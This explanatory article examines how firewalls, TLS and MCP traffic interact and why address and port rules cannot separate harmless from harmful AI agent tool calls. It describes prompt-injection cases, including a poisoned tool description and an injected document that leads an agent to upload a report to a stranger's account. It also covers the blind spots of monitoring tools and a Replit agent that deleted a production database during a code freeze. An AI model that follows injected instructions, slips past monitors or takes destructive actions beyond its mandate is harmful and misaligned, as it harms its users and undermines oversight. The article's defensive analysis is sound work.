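# Network firewalls and AI agent traffic: the limits of address and port filtering, and what agent-aware inspection requires

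## What does a firewall check, and what does an AI agent send?

A network firewall is a device or program that controls which traffic may pass between networks or between individual machines. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as looking up a record, sending an email or deleting a file. Many of those tools run on other machines, so the agent's requests cross the network and reach any firewalls along the way. Firewalls filter traffic mainly by addresses and connections, but the harm an agent can do lies in the content of its requests. How much of that content a firewall can inspect depends on its type and on encryption.

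### Packets, ports and the five-tuple

Computers send data over a network in small blocks called packets. Each packet has a header, which holds delivery information, and a payload, which holds the data. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the four layers of internet protocols that build these packets. The application layer holds the data a program sends, such as a web request. Below it, the transport layer, usually the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), carries the data between two programs. The IP layer moves packets from one machine to another, and the hardware layer puts them on the cable or radio link. Each layer treats everything it receives from the layer above as its payload and adds its own header.

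An IP address such as 192.0.2.71 identifies a machine. A port is a number that identifies a service on that machine. A web server normally listens on port 80 for plain traffic and port 443 for encrypted traffic. The sender also opens a port, so that the reply reaches the right program. The source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol together identify a network connection. Engineers call these fields the five-tuple.

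Port numbers are only a convention. A program can send chat messages over TCP port 80, a case that NIST's 2009 guidelines mention, and a firewall rule based on that port will treat them as web browsing.

### Three kinds of firewall

The simplest kind of firewall is the packet filter, which compares each packet's header with a list of rules, often from the top down until one matches, and then passes or drops the packet. One rule might let any machine in an office reach any outside address on TCP port 443. Rules can also block outbound traffic, for instance to stop an organisation's computers from reaching outside file-transfer servers. NIST recommends blocking whatever the organisation's policy does not expressly permit. A packet filter ignores the payload. It also keeps no record of earlier packets, so a packet with a forged header that marks it as part of an existing connection may get through.

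A stateful firewall closes that gap by tracking connections. Suppose a computer inside the office, 192.168.1.100, tries to connect to 192.0.2.71 outside. If the firewall's rules allow the attempt, it adds a row to a state table with both addresses, both ports and the status "initiated". Once the two machines complete the three-message handshake that opens a TCP connection, the firewall changes the status to "established". It then allows later packets that match the row and blocks stray packets that match no row. Many products also check the sequence numbers in TCP headers and reject packets that arrive out of sequence.

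The User Datagram Protocol (UDP), the other common transport protocol, has no handshake to follow, so the firewall can record only addresses and ports, and it deletes the row after a fixed time. It lets in the answer to a domain-name lookup only if the lookup went out through the firewall first.

"State" here means the state of the connection. The table records that two machines are communicating over TCP, but nothing about what one program has requested of the other.

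An application-aware firewall goes further and reads the payload, a technique with the common name deep packet inspection. NIST's 2009 guidelines already cover it, under the label "stateful protocol analysis". The inspection engine has a model of how particular protocols normally behave, and it can therefore act on what an application is doing:

- It can recognise chat traffic on port 80, or an email attachment of a type that the organisation forbids.
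- It can check the arguments of a command. A username 1,000 characters long is suspicious, and more so if it contains binary data.
- It can notice a command that arrives without the earlier command on which it depends.
- It can block the "put" command of the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which writes a file to the server.

The FTP rule blocks uploads but allows the rest of the protocol, so it separates writes from reads within a single kind of connection. Agent traffic requires a very similar distinction. Not all firewalls, then, are limited to checking ports.

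But deep packet inspection requires a parser for the protocol and content that the firewall can read. NIst describes the first requirement for application proxies, which are firewalls that stand between two machines and hold a separate connection to each. Every protocol needs its own proxy component, and the generic components that vendors supply for unfamiliar protocols let the traffic tunnel through. To read encrypted content, some proxies can decrypt traffic, examine it and encrypt it again before sending it on. This requires the proxy to end the encrypted connection itself, which is called TLS termination, after Transport Layer Security, the usual encryption protocol. Data that the proxy cannot decrypt passes to the application unexamined.

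This inspection takes time, and in 2009 some proxies handled high-bandwidth or real-time traffic poorly. NIST's more recent *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* (2022) lists deep packet inspection and TLS decryption among the capabilities of "next-generation" firewalls, a product class distinguished by its ability to interpret application data. Commercial firewalls that can decrypt traffic are therefore not unusual, but an organisation still has to turn decryption on and specify what the firewall should look for.

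### What an agent sends

A language model produces text, so it cannot look up the weather or change a file without the software around it. That software gives the model a list of tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools with given arguments, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from.

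*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a paper on access control for agents' tools, illustrates the loop with an agent that writes documentation for a code repository. The agent first collects the available tools, which read files, write files and fetch web pages. It then sends the user's request and the context to the model. The model chooses every tool call that follows, with no further request from the user. It first replies with a call to read a source file, and the agent runs the call and returns the file's contents to the model. The next reply may be a call to fetch a web page about an interface the code uses. Eventually the model calls the writing tool with the finished text. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, or when the agent ends it because of a timeout or too many calls.

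Agents and tools need a common format for these exchanges. The most widely adopted is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 that lets AI applications discover and call tools and read data. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. The MCP server is the program that offers tools or data and executes the calls. The client is a small component inside the host that manages the connection to a server, and each server has its own client. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the context it needs.

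An MCP server may run on the same computer as the host or elsewhere on the internet. Bühler and colleagues note that local servers exchange messages with the host through the operating system's standard input and output. These messages never become packets, so a network firewall cannot check them, although the local server may open network connections of its own. Calls to a remote server travel over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

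In both cases the messages use JSON-RPC. JSON is a plain-text format for names and values, and a JSON-RPC message is a JSON object that names a method to run and its parameters. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification, a client sends `tools/list` to learn which tools a server offers and `tools/call` to run one. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

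MCP connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that independent agents use to send each other messages and tasks.

Whatever a tool returns enters the same context as the user's instructions, and the model may confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. These instructions can be in a web page, a file or a tool's description. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a function named `get_company_data` whose altered description leads the agent to read confidential information.

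When an agent is manipulated, its network traffic may change little. The calls still come from the usual machine in the usual format. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026), a study of how network monitoring tools respond to MCP traffic, calls a manipulated agent's traffic "structurally identical to benign agent activity", with the threat in the payload. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that had access to a live production database and deleted it during a code freeze after empty inputs confused it.

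### One weather lookup, layer by layer

Now take a call that nobody would want to block. A user asks an assistant about the weather in Seattle. The host has already fetched the server's tool list, which includes `get_weather`, a one-line description of it and its single required argument, a location. The model selects that tool and supplies the city. The client then builds a JSON-RPC message. In the example that the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* specification gives, the core of the message is:

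```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather",
            "arguments": {"location": "Seattle, WA"}}}
```

The full message also contains the protocol version, the name and version of the client program, and a number that pairs the request with its reply.

The client puts this message into the body of an HTTP POST request, the sort of request a browser uses to submit a form, with headers that repeat the method and the tool name for intermediaries. Every call to the server goes to the same path, such as `/mcp`, whichever tool it names, so a filter that checks only web addresses cannot distinguish the weather tool from any other tool there. The protocol also does not link one request to the next, because its July 2026 revision removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

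The next step is encryption with TLS, which turns HTTP into HTTPS. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies two stages, the first of which is a handshake. The client sends a ClientHello message, which typically contains its share of a key exchange, and the server replies with its own share. Both sides compute the same secret keys from the two shares, but an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot compute them. The server also proves its identity, usually with a certificate.

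In the second stage, TLS cuts the HTTP request into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one. Each record travels over the network as a five-byte header followed by ciphertext. The header gives the record type, an obsolete version number and the length. Once encryption has started, the type is always 23 and the version number is always the same, so an observer can learn something only from the length, which the sender may obscure by padding the record. The weather request is small and would normally fit in a single record. Encryption also protects the record against changes. If a firewall without the keys altered one byte, decryption would fail and the receiver would end the connection. Such a firewall can let the traffic through or cut it off, but it can't remove one dangerous argument and forward the rest.

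The ClientHello message in the handshake normally includes the server's domain name in readable form, so a firewall can act on it. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) specifies an extension that encrypts this name as well. When the client and server both use it, an observer can still see which service provider the client has contacted, but not which of the sites served by that provider.

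TLS needs a reliable, ordered stream of bytes, which TCP supplies. TCP splits the TLS records into segments where necessary, numbers the bytes and adds the source and destination ports. IP adds the source and destination addresses. If the client in the earlier example uses port 1030, the five-tuple of the weather call is source address 192.168.1.100, destination address 192.0.2.71, source port 1030, destination port 443 and protocol TCP. The server replies over the same connection with a JSON object that contains the weather in a line or two of text, and the client passes it to the model.

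In this exchange, a packet filter can detect that an office computer contacted an outside machine on the port for encrypted web traffic. A stateful firewall can also check that the connection opened properly. The reference to Seattle is encrypted, so neither can read it unless someone decrypts the record.

Sohail tested this division in a small network where a traffic generator sent MCP requests to a mock server and standard monitoring tools recorded the traffic. With ordinary TLS on port 443, the tools captured handshakes, IP addresses, TCP ports and flow statistics such as timing and volume. They could also compute a fingerprint of the ClientHello, which identified the client as a program rather than a browser. Sohail then placed a decrypting proxy on the path and configured the client to trust the proxy's certificate authority, which vouches for certificates. The client therefore accepted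 the proxy in place of the server, and monitoring tools beyond the proxy could read method names and full arguments, including terminal commands, SQL database queries and local file paths. The traffic was artificial, but there is little reason to expect real servers to differ, because the result follows from the design of TLS.

| Layer | What it holds for the weather call | Readable without decryption? | Kind of firewall that reads it |
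|---|---|---|---|
| IP header | Both addresses, transport protocol | Yes | All three |
| TCP header | Both ports, sequence numbers, connection flags | Yes | Packet filter (ports); stateful firewall (ports and connection state) |
| TLS handshake and record header | Server's domain name, record length | Yes, except a domain name that the client has encrypted | Application-aware firewall |
| HTTP request | POST to `/mcp`, headers | No | Application-aware firewall with TLS termination |
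| JSON-RPC body | `tools/call`, `get_weather`, "Seattle, WA" | No | Application-aware firewall with TLS termination and a parser for MCP |

The body, shown in the bottom row, identifies the client program but does not include the user's original question or the earlier calls, because under MCP the conversation stays with the host. That doesn't matter for a weather lookup, but the right decision about a call that deletes a customer's records may depend on who asked for the deletion and what the agent had just been reading. Which facts about an agent's action can an inspector on the path recover, and at which layer?

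## Why do addresses, ports and traffic patterns reveal so little about an agent?

A firewall that does not decrypt traffic can learn very few of the facts that determine whether an agent's action is safe. It sees only the five-tuple and whatever else the encrypted connection leaves readable. That is often enough for ordinary network administration. For example, a rule that keeps a payroll server off the internet needs only addresses and ports.

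### The five-tuple, field by field

The destination port is the least informative field. Calls to remote MCP servers travel over HTTPS, as do the agent's calls to its language model, software updates and nearly everything people do in a browser. All of this traffic normally goes to port 443, so an organisation that blocked the port would lose access to the web. The source port is a temporary number that the operating system picks for each connection. The transport protocol is usually TCP, or UDP if both sides use HTTP/3, whether the call is harmless or harmful.

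The destination address is more useful, but many online services are delivered through a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose machines answer for many unrelated sites from the same addresses. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, met this problem when they built Agent Detector, a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. A few AI providers, including Anthropic, publish address ranges reserved for their own service, and a connection to one of those ranges identifies the provider. For a service on a shared CDN, Agent Detector could identify the provider only during the one to five minutes that the service's name stayed in the computer's cache of recent domain-name lookups. A firewall elsewhere on the network cannot read that cache, although it may log unencrypted lookups as they pass.

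Even an address that belongs to a single service identifies only that service, which may have thousands of customers. Some services exist to pass requests on to others. Canale and Soulis cite OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of language models through one interface, so an agent's traffic goes to OpenRouter whichever model it uses.

The source address has the opposite problem, because one address may be shared by many agents. IP addresses identify network interfaces, and an individual proposal submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, argues that this design no longer fits AI agents. Canale and Soulis note that an approved application and an unapproved script are indistinguishable from the network when they run on the same laptop and call the same provider. A working agent also fits in a few dozen lines of Python and may run for only a few seconds. On cloud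 platforms that reassign addresses, a rule for that agent's address can soon apply to a different program.

The number of requests from an address also does not reflect what its user asked for. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that groups of agents generate their own requests as they reason, branch, retry and exchange information. Packet headers were not designed to identify which agent acted or for whom.

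A firewall that decrypts traffic can also filter on web addresses and HTTP methods, which helps with many conventional web services. Such a service might use `GET /files/17` to read a file and `DELETE /files/17` to remove it, so a rule on the method can separate the two. That rule fails with MCP, which uses the same method and path for every call.

### Two uploads with the same flow record

Suppose a company approves a cloud storage service and lets its agents use the service's MCP server. In the morning, an agent uploads a quarterly report to the company's account. In the afternoon the agent reads a document that contains a prompt injection, and it uploads the same report to a stranger's account on the same service. Firewalls commonly keep a flow record, which is a short summary of each connection. With invented figures, the two records might look like this:

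| Field | Upload to the company's account | Upload to the stranger's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 192.168.1.100 | 192.168.1.100 |
| Source port | 50112 | 50347 |
| Destination address | 192.0.2.80 | 192.0.2.80 |
| Destination port | 443 | 443 |
| Transport protocol | TCP | TCP |
| Server name | mcp.storage.example | mcp.storage.example |
| Data sent | 2.1 MB | 2.1 MB |
| Duration | 1.8 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

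Only the source port differs, as it would between any two connections. The account is identified in the arguments of the tool call or in the access token sent with it, and TLS encrypts both. No firewall rule based on the fields in this table can allow the first upload and block the second.

Some services give each customer a separate domain name, as Microsoft's Azure does for the OpenAI models it hosts. A firewall that reads server names could then allow the company's own name and block the rest, and the two records would no longer match. The problem remains where all customers share one name, so an organisation choosing a storage service for its agents has good reason to ask whether it gives each customer a separate one.

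Messaging platforms present the same difficulty as storage. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note that these platforms' servers deliver messages to trustworthy and malicious accounts alike. They recommend additional filtering at the application level, for example by restricting which accounts an agent may contact.

### What address filtering does well

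The stranger received the report only because the company had approved the storage service. If the injected instructions had named a server that was not on the company's list, the firewall would have blocked the connection every time, because nothing in the model's output can change the firewall's rule.

This is an advantage over telling an agent in its prompt never to send files to outsiders, because a prompt injection may override that instruction. The central argument of *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) is that an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so enforcement should sit outside it. The paper also proposes that an agent have no network access by default and receive each destination as an explicit, revocable permission. It adds that a policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the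 point that enforces it, a condition borrowed from Ethane, an earlier research system that enforced network policy from a central controller.

An allowlist, which is a list of approved destinations, also needs no decryption or MCP parser, and a person can read and check it. An agent with a narrow job, such as copying records from one internal database to one internal ticketing system, might need only two entries. For that agent, an allowlist could block most of the routes data might take out of the network.

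Agents often lack even this protection. Pirch and colleagues compared four popular open-source agents that run on a user's machine. OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering. IronClaw checked requests from its sandboxed tools against a list of permitted web addresses. Only NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, filtered outbound traffic more generally. They recommend uniform rules for web browsing, messaging, email and shell commands, because a rule that covers only one of these leaves the others open.

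Tran and colleagues call address filtering on its own "coarse connectivity control". It can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved party, but it cannot stop the agent from oversharing with an approved one. An agent may have permission to use both a health application and a restaurant-booking service, but sending a user's medical details may be appropriate for the first and a privacy violation for the second. Tran and colleagues have not tested their proposed architecture, but this limit follows from the fact that address rules check addresses, not the content being sent.

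The protection an allowlist provides therefore depends on what the approved services accept. Storage, email, messaging and code-hosting services help make a general-purpose agent useful, but they accept data from anyone with an account, so each one an organisation approves adds a route for data to leave.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

A firewall can learn somewhat more than the five-tuple without decrypting anything. The ClientHello normally includes the server's domain name in readable form, which allows more precise rules than a CDN's shared address. It also yields a fingerprint of the client. JA3 and JA4, two common methods, condense the message's details into a short code characteristic of the software library that opened the connection. Sohail looked up the fingerprint of the Python client in the study's test network and found no match in a database of fingerprints linked to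 malware. This result is reassuring about the library, but it doesn't show what the agent does, because a weather assistant and an agent that deletes records can use the same library.

The sizes and timing of encrypted messages can reveal some information about their contents. Many language models send their replies in small pieces as they generate them, and the length of each encrypted record can vary with the length of the text inside. Canale and Soulis cite work by Weiss and colleagues that used this effect to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes the general procedure. An observer collects encrypted traffic for which the model, the category of prompt or the task shared by several agents is already known, trains a classifier on it, and uses the classifier to infer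 the same information from new traffic.

Encryption, then, does not hide everything. But a firewall needs to know what an agent is doing to other systems, and the results on that question are much weaker. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs across 20 tasks and matched it to the agents' own logs. Most of the tasks were legitimate, such as answering questions or writing code, and three involved cybersecurity misuse. It then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods, which could use packet headers, directions, sizes and timing but not IP addresses.

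Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, even though all 13 classified runs as benign or malicious with at least 90% accuracy. Accuracy is misleading here because the test set held 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run benign would have scored 90.4%. One method got exactly that score while catching 3 of the 20 malicious runs.

Four of the methods caught nearly every run in which an agent attacked a web application, because scanning and probing produced distinctive traffic. The same four caught none of the runs that involved malicious code generation or sandbox evasion. In those runs, the traffic resembled ordinary programming, and encryption hid the harmful code.

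Some methods did far better. Deep Fingerprinting, which was originally developed to recognise which website someone is visiting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised only two false alarms. The true detection rate is uncertain because there were so few malicious runs, but even if these error rates held, the method would be hard to use for blocking. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, then among 100,000 runs it would catch 85 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,100 harmless ones, or roughly 13 false alarms for each real detection.

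Li and colleagues also tested whether the methods could identify individual steps, which they had sorted into 47 groups such as searching the web or fetching a page. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2% across the eight methods, and most of the correct answers came from the ten most common groups. One method misclassified 37 of 204 page fetches as searches. Since the methods often got even the general type of step wrong, there is little reason to expect the size or timing of packets to reveal a much finer detail, such as which account receives an uploaded file.

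The test conditions favoured the methods in two ways. The training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks, so the methods were never tested on an unfamiliar kind of work. The recordings also included the agents' calls to their language models, which provided much of the information the methods used. When the researchers removed those calls, the accuracy of eight methods at recognising the general type of task fell by 4.31 percentage points on average. Those calls would not pass through a firewall in front of an MCP server. However, none of the 13 methods was designed for agents, and purpose-built ones may do better.

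Canale and Soulis nevertheless give a reason to expect a limit to detection based on behaviour. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically, for example by starting the same processes and connecting at the same times, but differ in identities such as the name of the remote service. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both programs the same way. If one is an agent and the other an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the script.

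One test ran 12 synthetic agents on a single workstation. Some had twins that ran the same script but contacted a service unrelated to AI. One behavioural rule flagged any script interpreter that held a connection on port 443 and had started a command shell. That rule and a broader one both flagged every twin, even though they used information about processes that a network firewall lacks. Agent Detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

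The argument covers only exact twins, and Canale and Soulis accept that finer timing features might separate real agents from real scripts. But the two uploads to the storage service are harder to tell apart. Both the behaviour and the identity of the service are the same, so Agent Detector's extra check would not help.

### Encrypted Client Hello and the cost of decryption

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides some of the remaining information by replacing the readable server name with a public name that belongs to the hosting provider. Rescorla and colleagues point out that the destination address stays visible, as does the domain-name lookup unless the client encrypts it too.

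This can make a firewall rule meant for one domain apply to many others. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues found single configurations at Cloudflare, a large CDN, that covered more than a million domains under one public name. A firewall that filters by that name has to block or allow all of them together.

In February 2025, only 8.2% of 13.4 million scanned domains supported Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), and Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. Later that year, about one in five Firefox users made an ECH connection on a given day. Many agents, however, rely on general-purpose encryption libraries rather than browsers. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used, did not support ECH as of early 2026, while the Go programming language's standard library did. ECH had therefore probably hidden few agents' destinations by then, but a library update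 could change that.

Organisations can also keep the server name visible on machines they manage. Rescorla and colleagues mention disabling ECH through central policy, which works if the client software applies the setting. Another option is an explicit proxy, which receives the server name from the client program even if the handshake hides it.

TLS termination recovers much more, since the proxy can read the name, the path and the whole JSON-RPC message. The costs are considerable:

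- **Privacy.** The proxy holds the readable content of everything it decrypts, including passwords, access tokens and employees' personal messages. Anyone who breaks into it gains the same access. Some organisations limit the exposure by leaving certain sites encrypted, such as banks and clinics, and they usually select those sites by server name. Corrata's *Living with ECH* (2025) warns that regulated firms which can no longer decrypt selectively may have to decrypt everything. Corrata is a security vendor with an interest in the matter, but a firewall plainly can't exempt a site whose name it can't read.
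- **Computing.** The work of decrypting and re-encrypting grows with the traffic, and an agent can make many calls in quick succession.
- **Broken clients.** A program must trust the proxy's certificate authority. Some programs ship with their own list of authorities, and others accept only one particular certificate, so they refuse the connection until someone reconfigures them, if they allow it at all. ECH adds another complication. If the client accepts the proxy's certificate for the provider's public name, it can retry without ECH. Otherwise the connection may fail.

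### Standard monitoring tools and MCP traffic

Decryption also helps only if some tool can interpret the result. Sohail's study is the most direct measurement of how existing tools respond to MCP. Agents contact servers at machine speed and often at short intervals, as some malware does when it polls its operator's server for instructions (beaconing). Monitoring tools might therefore raise false alarms about harmless agents, or might ignore agent traffic altogether.

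The traffic generator produced eleven profiles. One imitated a person browsing, one routine automation, and two beaconing malware. The rest imitated MCP use, including a single agent that pauses between tool calls, a group of agents that sends requests continuously, and a server that returns large results. Each profile ran over ordinary TLS, TLS with a decrypting proxy, and unencrypted HTTP. Sohail ran every combination five times, for 60 seconds each time, for a total of 165 runs.

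Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, checked the traffic against 44,236 active rules for known malware and suspicious patterns. It produced no actionable alerts on any MCP profile, even when the proxy had decrypted the messages. Its only alerts were on unencrypted HTTP, averaging 0.25 per run in two profiles. Sohail traced them to a header that the traffic generator had left out.

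Harmless traffic should not trigger alerts. Sohail also concludes that unauthorised tool calls, remote commands and data theft over MCP would pass without alerts unless someone writes rules for the protocol. That is plausible, because general malware rules don't define what a tool call is or who may make one. But the experiment included no harmful calls, so it neither tested this conclusion nor measured a detection rate. A payload that contained known malicious code might well match an existing rule.

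The second tool, RITA, looks for beaconing by examining the gaps between logged connections for each pair of machines. It calculates the Bowley skewness of the gaps, (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1), where Q1, Q2 and Q3 are their quartiles. It also calculates their median absolute deviation, which describes how widely they vary. Malware that connects every 60 seconds, give or take a second, has a skewness near zero and a small deviation. RITA combines the measures into a score from 0 to 1, and Sohail treats 0.8 or more as a reason to act.

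All eleven profiles scored 0.0, including the two that imitated malware and had regular timing by design. Sohail attributes the malware profiles' zeros to a lack of data. Each run left fewer than 12 connection records, and RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few to calculate stable quartiles. The faster malware profile sent about 600 requests in a minute, but RITA counts connections, and many requests can share one TCP connection.

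The simplest explanation for the MCP profiles' zeros is that their connection counts, which Sohail does not report, fell below the same minimum as the malware's. Sohail instead attributes the zeros to a "genuine detection gap" caused by a language model's irregular pauses, which is hard to accept. Irregular pauses cannot explain the score of 0.0 for the group of agents, because that profile had regular timing. For the single agent, the study drew the gaps from a lognormal distribution with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. If the unit is seconds, the average gap is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 5.1 seconds, which allows only about 12 requests in a run and at most that many connections. The quartiles would be about 3.2, 4.5 and 6.3 seconds, which gives a mild skewness of 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

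The mock server also returned replies of random size, between 500 and 2,000 bytes in most profiles. A better test would run for hours against real servers, include malware that RITA can recognise under the same conditions, and mix harmful tool calls with harmless ones. For now, the study supports only the narrower claim that a large, widely used rule set did not react to ordinary MCP traffic, with or without decryption.

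### An agent label in the handshake

Sohail proposes that agents identify their traffic during the TLS handshake, using an existing extension called ALPN. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation Extension* (Friedl, Popov and colleagues, 2014) specified ALPN for cases where several application protocols share one port. The client lists the protocols it can use and the server selects one. A browser might offer `h2` (HTTP/2), for example. Under Sohail's proposal, an agent would offer a label such as `mcp/1.0`.

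The label's main benefit would be selective decryption. A firewall could send labeled connections to a TLS-terminating proxy and leave employees' browsing encrypted, which would reduce both the loss of privacy and the computing load. It could also block agent traffic from parts of the network where no agent should be running. For both uses, the firewall wouldn't have to guess from timing or fingerprints which traffic comes from agents.

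But the label fits awkwardly into ALPN. In a specification for a related HTTP header, the IETF describes an ALPN identifier as naming "an entire application protocol stack, not a single protocol layer". MCP runs over HTTP, which has several versions, so a label for MCP would also have to indicate the HTTP version. Clients, servers and proxies would all need to agree on what the label means. ECH would hide the label, because it encrypts the client's list of protocols along with the server name. Even without ECH, TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's reply, so a firewall could read which protocols the client offered but not which one the server selected.

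The label is also voluntary, since the client software writes it. A connection that carries it probably comes from an agent, but unlabelled traffic could come from anything, including agents whose developers never added the feature. An organisation could use the label to route its own well-configured agents, but it would be unwise to relax its checks on everything else. And because the handshake is readable, every network along the path could see that an agent is at work.

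Both uploads to the storage service would carry the same label. Sohail also proposes inspection rules that parse MCP messages and check the arguments of tool calls. These rules could distinguish the two uploads if the inspector can decrypt the traffic and interpret the messages correctly.

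## What must an inspector do to read MCP correctly?

An inspector is any component on the path that reads agent messages and can allow, change or block them. To tell the two uploads to the storage service apart, it needs the name of the destination account, which is inside an encrypted JSON-RPC message. To reach that name, the inspector must terminate TLS, recognise the decrypted request as MCP, establish which protocol revision it uses, read the method and tool name, and check the arguments against the tool's definition. It then reads the reply. At every step, it can go wrong by interpreting a message differently from the server that acts on it.

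Suppose the storage server offers a tool named `upload_file`. With invented values, the morning's upload would look roughly like this after decryption:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: upload_file
Mcp-Param-Account: acme-finance
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "upload_file",
            "arguments": {"account": "acme-finance",
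                          "file": "q3-report.pdf",
                          "content": "JVBERi0xLjcK..."},
            "_meta": {...}}}
```

The afternoon's upload would have the stranger's account in place of `acme-finance`.

### Recognising MCP in decrypted traffic

MCP has no port or path of its own, and JSON-RPC is a weak sign of MCP because other protocols use it too. Better signs are MCP's method names, the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header, and the `Accept` header that MCP clients must send with every POST, which lists both plain JSON and event streams.

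Some requests will have none of these signs, and the inspector needs a rule for them. Envoy, an open-source proxy, has an MCP filter, and its *MCP (proto)* documents two modes. The default mode forwards requests without checking that they follow the MCP specification, and the other rejects those that don't. Forwarding makes sense on a route with mixed web traffic. On a route that leads only to an MCP server, the safe default is to reject, because forwarding lets a malformed message through unread and a lenient server might still execute it. The documentation also warns that the filter is unfinished and suits only deployments where the operator trusts both ends of the connection, a condition that a manipulated agent does not meet.

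### Two revisions of the protocol

The inspector next has to determine which MCP revision is in use, because the same bytes can mean different things under different revisions. Revisions are named by date, and the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls those up to 2025-11-25 "legacy" and those from 2026-07-28 "modern".

In revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol, described in *Transports*, a client starts with an `initialize` request that states its protocol version and capabilities. If the server replies with a session identifier, the client must include it in a header on every later request. The server can also send requests over an open stream, for instance to ask the user a question. The client answers in a separate POST whose body contains little more than an ID number and a result, so an inspector that missed the question cannot determine what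 the answer refers to. To follow this traffic, an inspector needs a table of sessions, much as a stateful firewall needs a table of connections.

MCP revision 2026-07-28 dropped the handshake and sessions. Google, which pushed for the change, says the motive was scaling, because a session tied each client to the machine that held its state in memory. Each request now declares its own version and capabilities in the `_meta` field, and a server must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection.

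| | Revision 2025-11-25 | Revision 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | `initialize` handshake | None; the client may ask for the server's versions with `server/discover` |
| Client's capabilities | Stated once, in the handshake | Stated in every request |
| Session | Optional `MCP-Session-Id` header | None |
| Method and tool name | In the body only | In the body and in headers |
| HTTP methods | POST, GET and DELETE | POST |
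| Server's questions to the client | Separate requests on a stream | Inside the reply to the client's own request |
| Broken reply stream | Client may resume it | Client must send a new request |
| Closing a reply stream | Does not cancel the request | Cancels the request |

This means the inspector doesn't need a session table. Any copy of the inspector can read any request, restarting one loses no protocol state, and each reply belongs to the POST that prompted it.

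But the inspector still needs to keep a record of earlier messages, because the request contains neither the agent's previous calls nor the tool's definition, which the server sent earlier in reply to `tools/list`. Servers that keep state between calls now do so with handles, which are identifiers that one tool returns and a later call repeats as an ordinary argument. If the storage server had a tool that opened a folder and returned `fld_82c1`, a later upload might name only that handle. The upload request would then not name the account, and an inspector could find it only from a record of which folder the handle belonged to.

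The client's name in `_meta` cannot replace that history. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the sender reports this name itself and nobody verifies it, so implementations should not base security decisions on it.

Inspectors will encounter traffic from both generations for some time. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, the official Ruby library serves both old and new clients without configuration. A server that still supports very old clients may treat a request with no version header as revision 2025-03-26.

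The safe default is to refuse old or undeclared versions. Where an organisation still depends on them, *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) suggests sending that traffic to a separate path that inspects message bodies. That path also needs the session table and must check messages in both directions.

An inspector that blocks a request should also return a JSON-RPC error the client recognises, rather than a bare HTTP error code. A client that supports both generations of MCP typically tries the modern one first. If it receives an HTTP error in the 400 range without a recognised MCP error in the body, it assumes the server is old and falls back to `initialize`. A bare code could therefore push the client onto the older protocol, which is harder to inspect. Posta (2026), in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, adds that clients often treat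 a bare code as a failed connection and disconnect, whereas an agent can read a JSON-RPC error and try something else.

### Headers that repeat the body

Before July 2026, an inspector had to parse a request's body just to tell whether it listed tools or called one. Körbächer gives the example of a rule that limits each customer to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute. Enforcing it meant parsing JSON at the edge of the network, and in most cases Körbächer had seen, nobody wrote such rules.

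In the new revision, clients copy the important fields into HTTP headers. `Mcp-Method` repeats the JSON-RPC method and is required on every request. `Mcp-Name` is required on `tools/call` requests, where it repeats the tool's name. It is also required when a client fetches a prompt template or reads a resource, such as a file. For a resource, it holds the resource's address.

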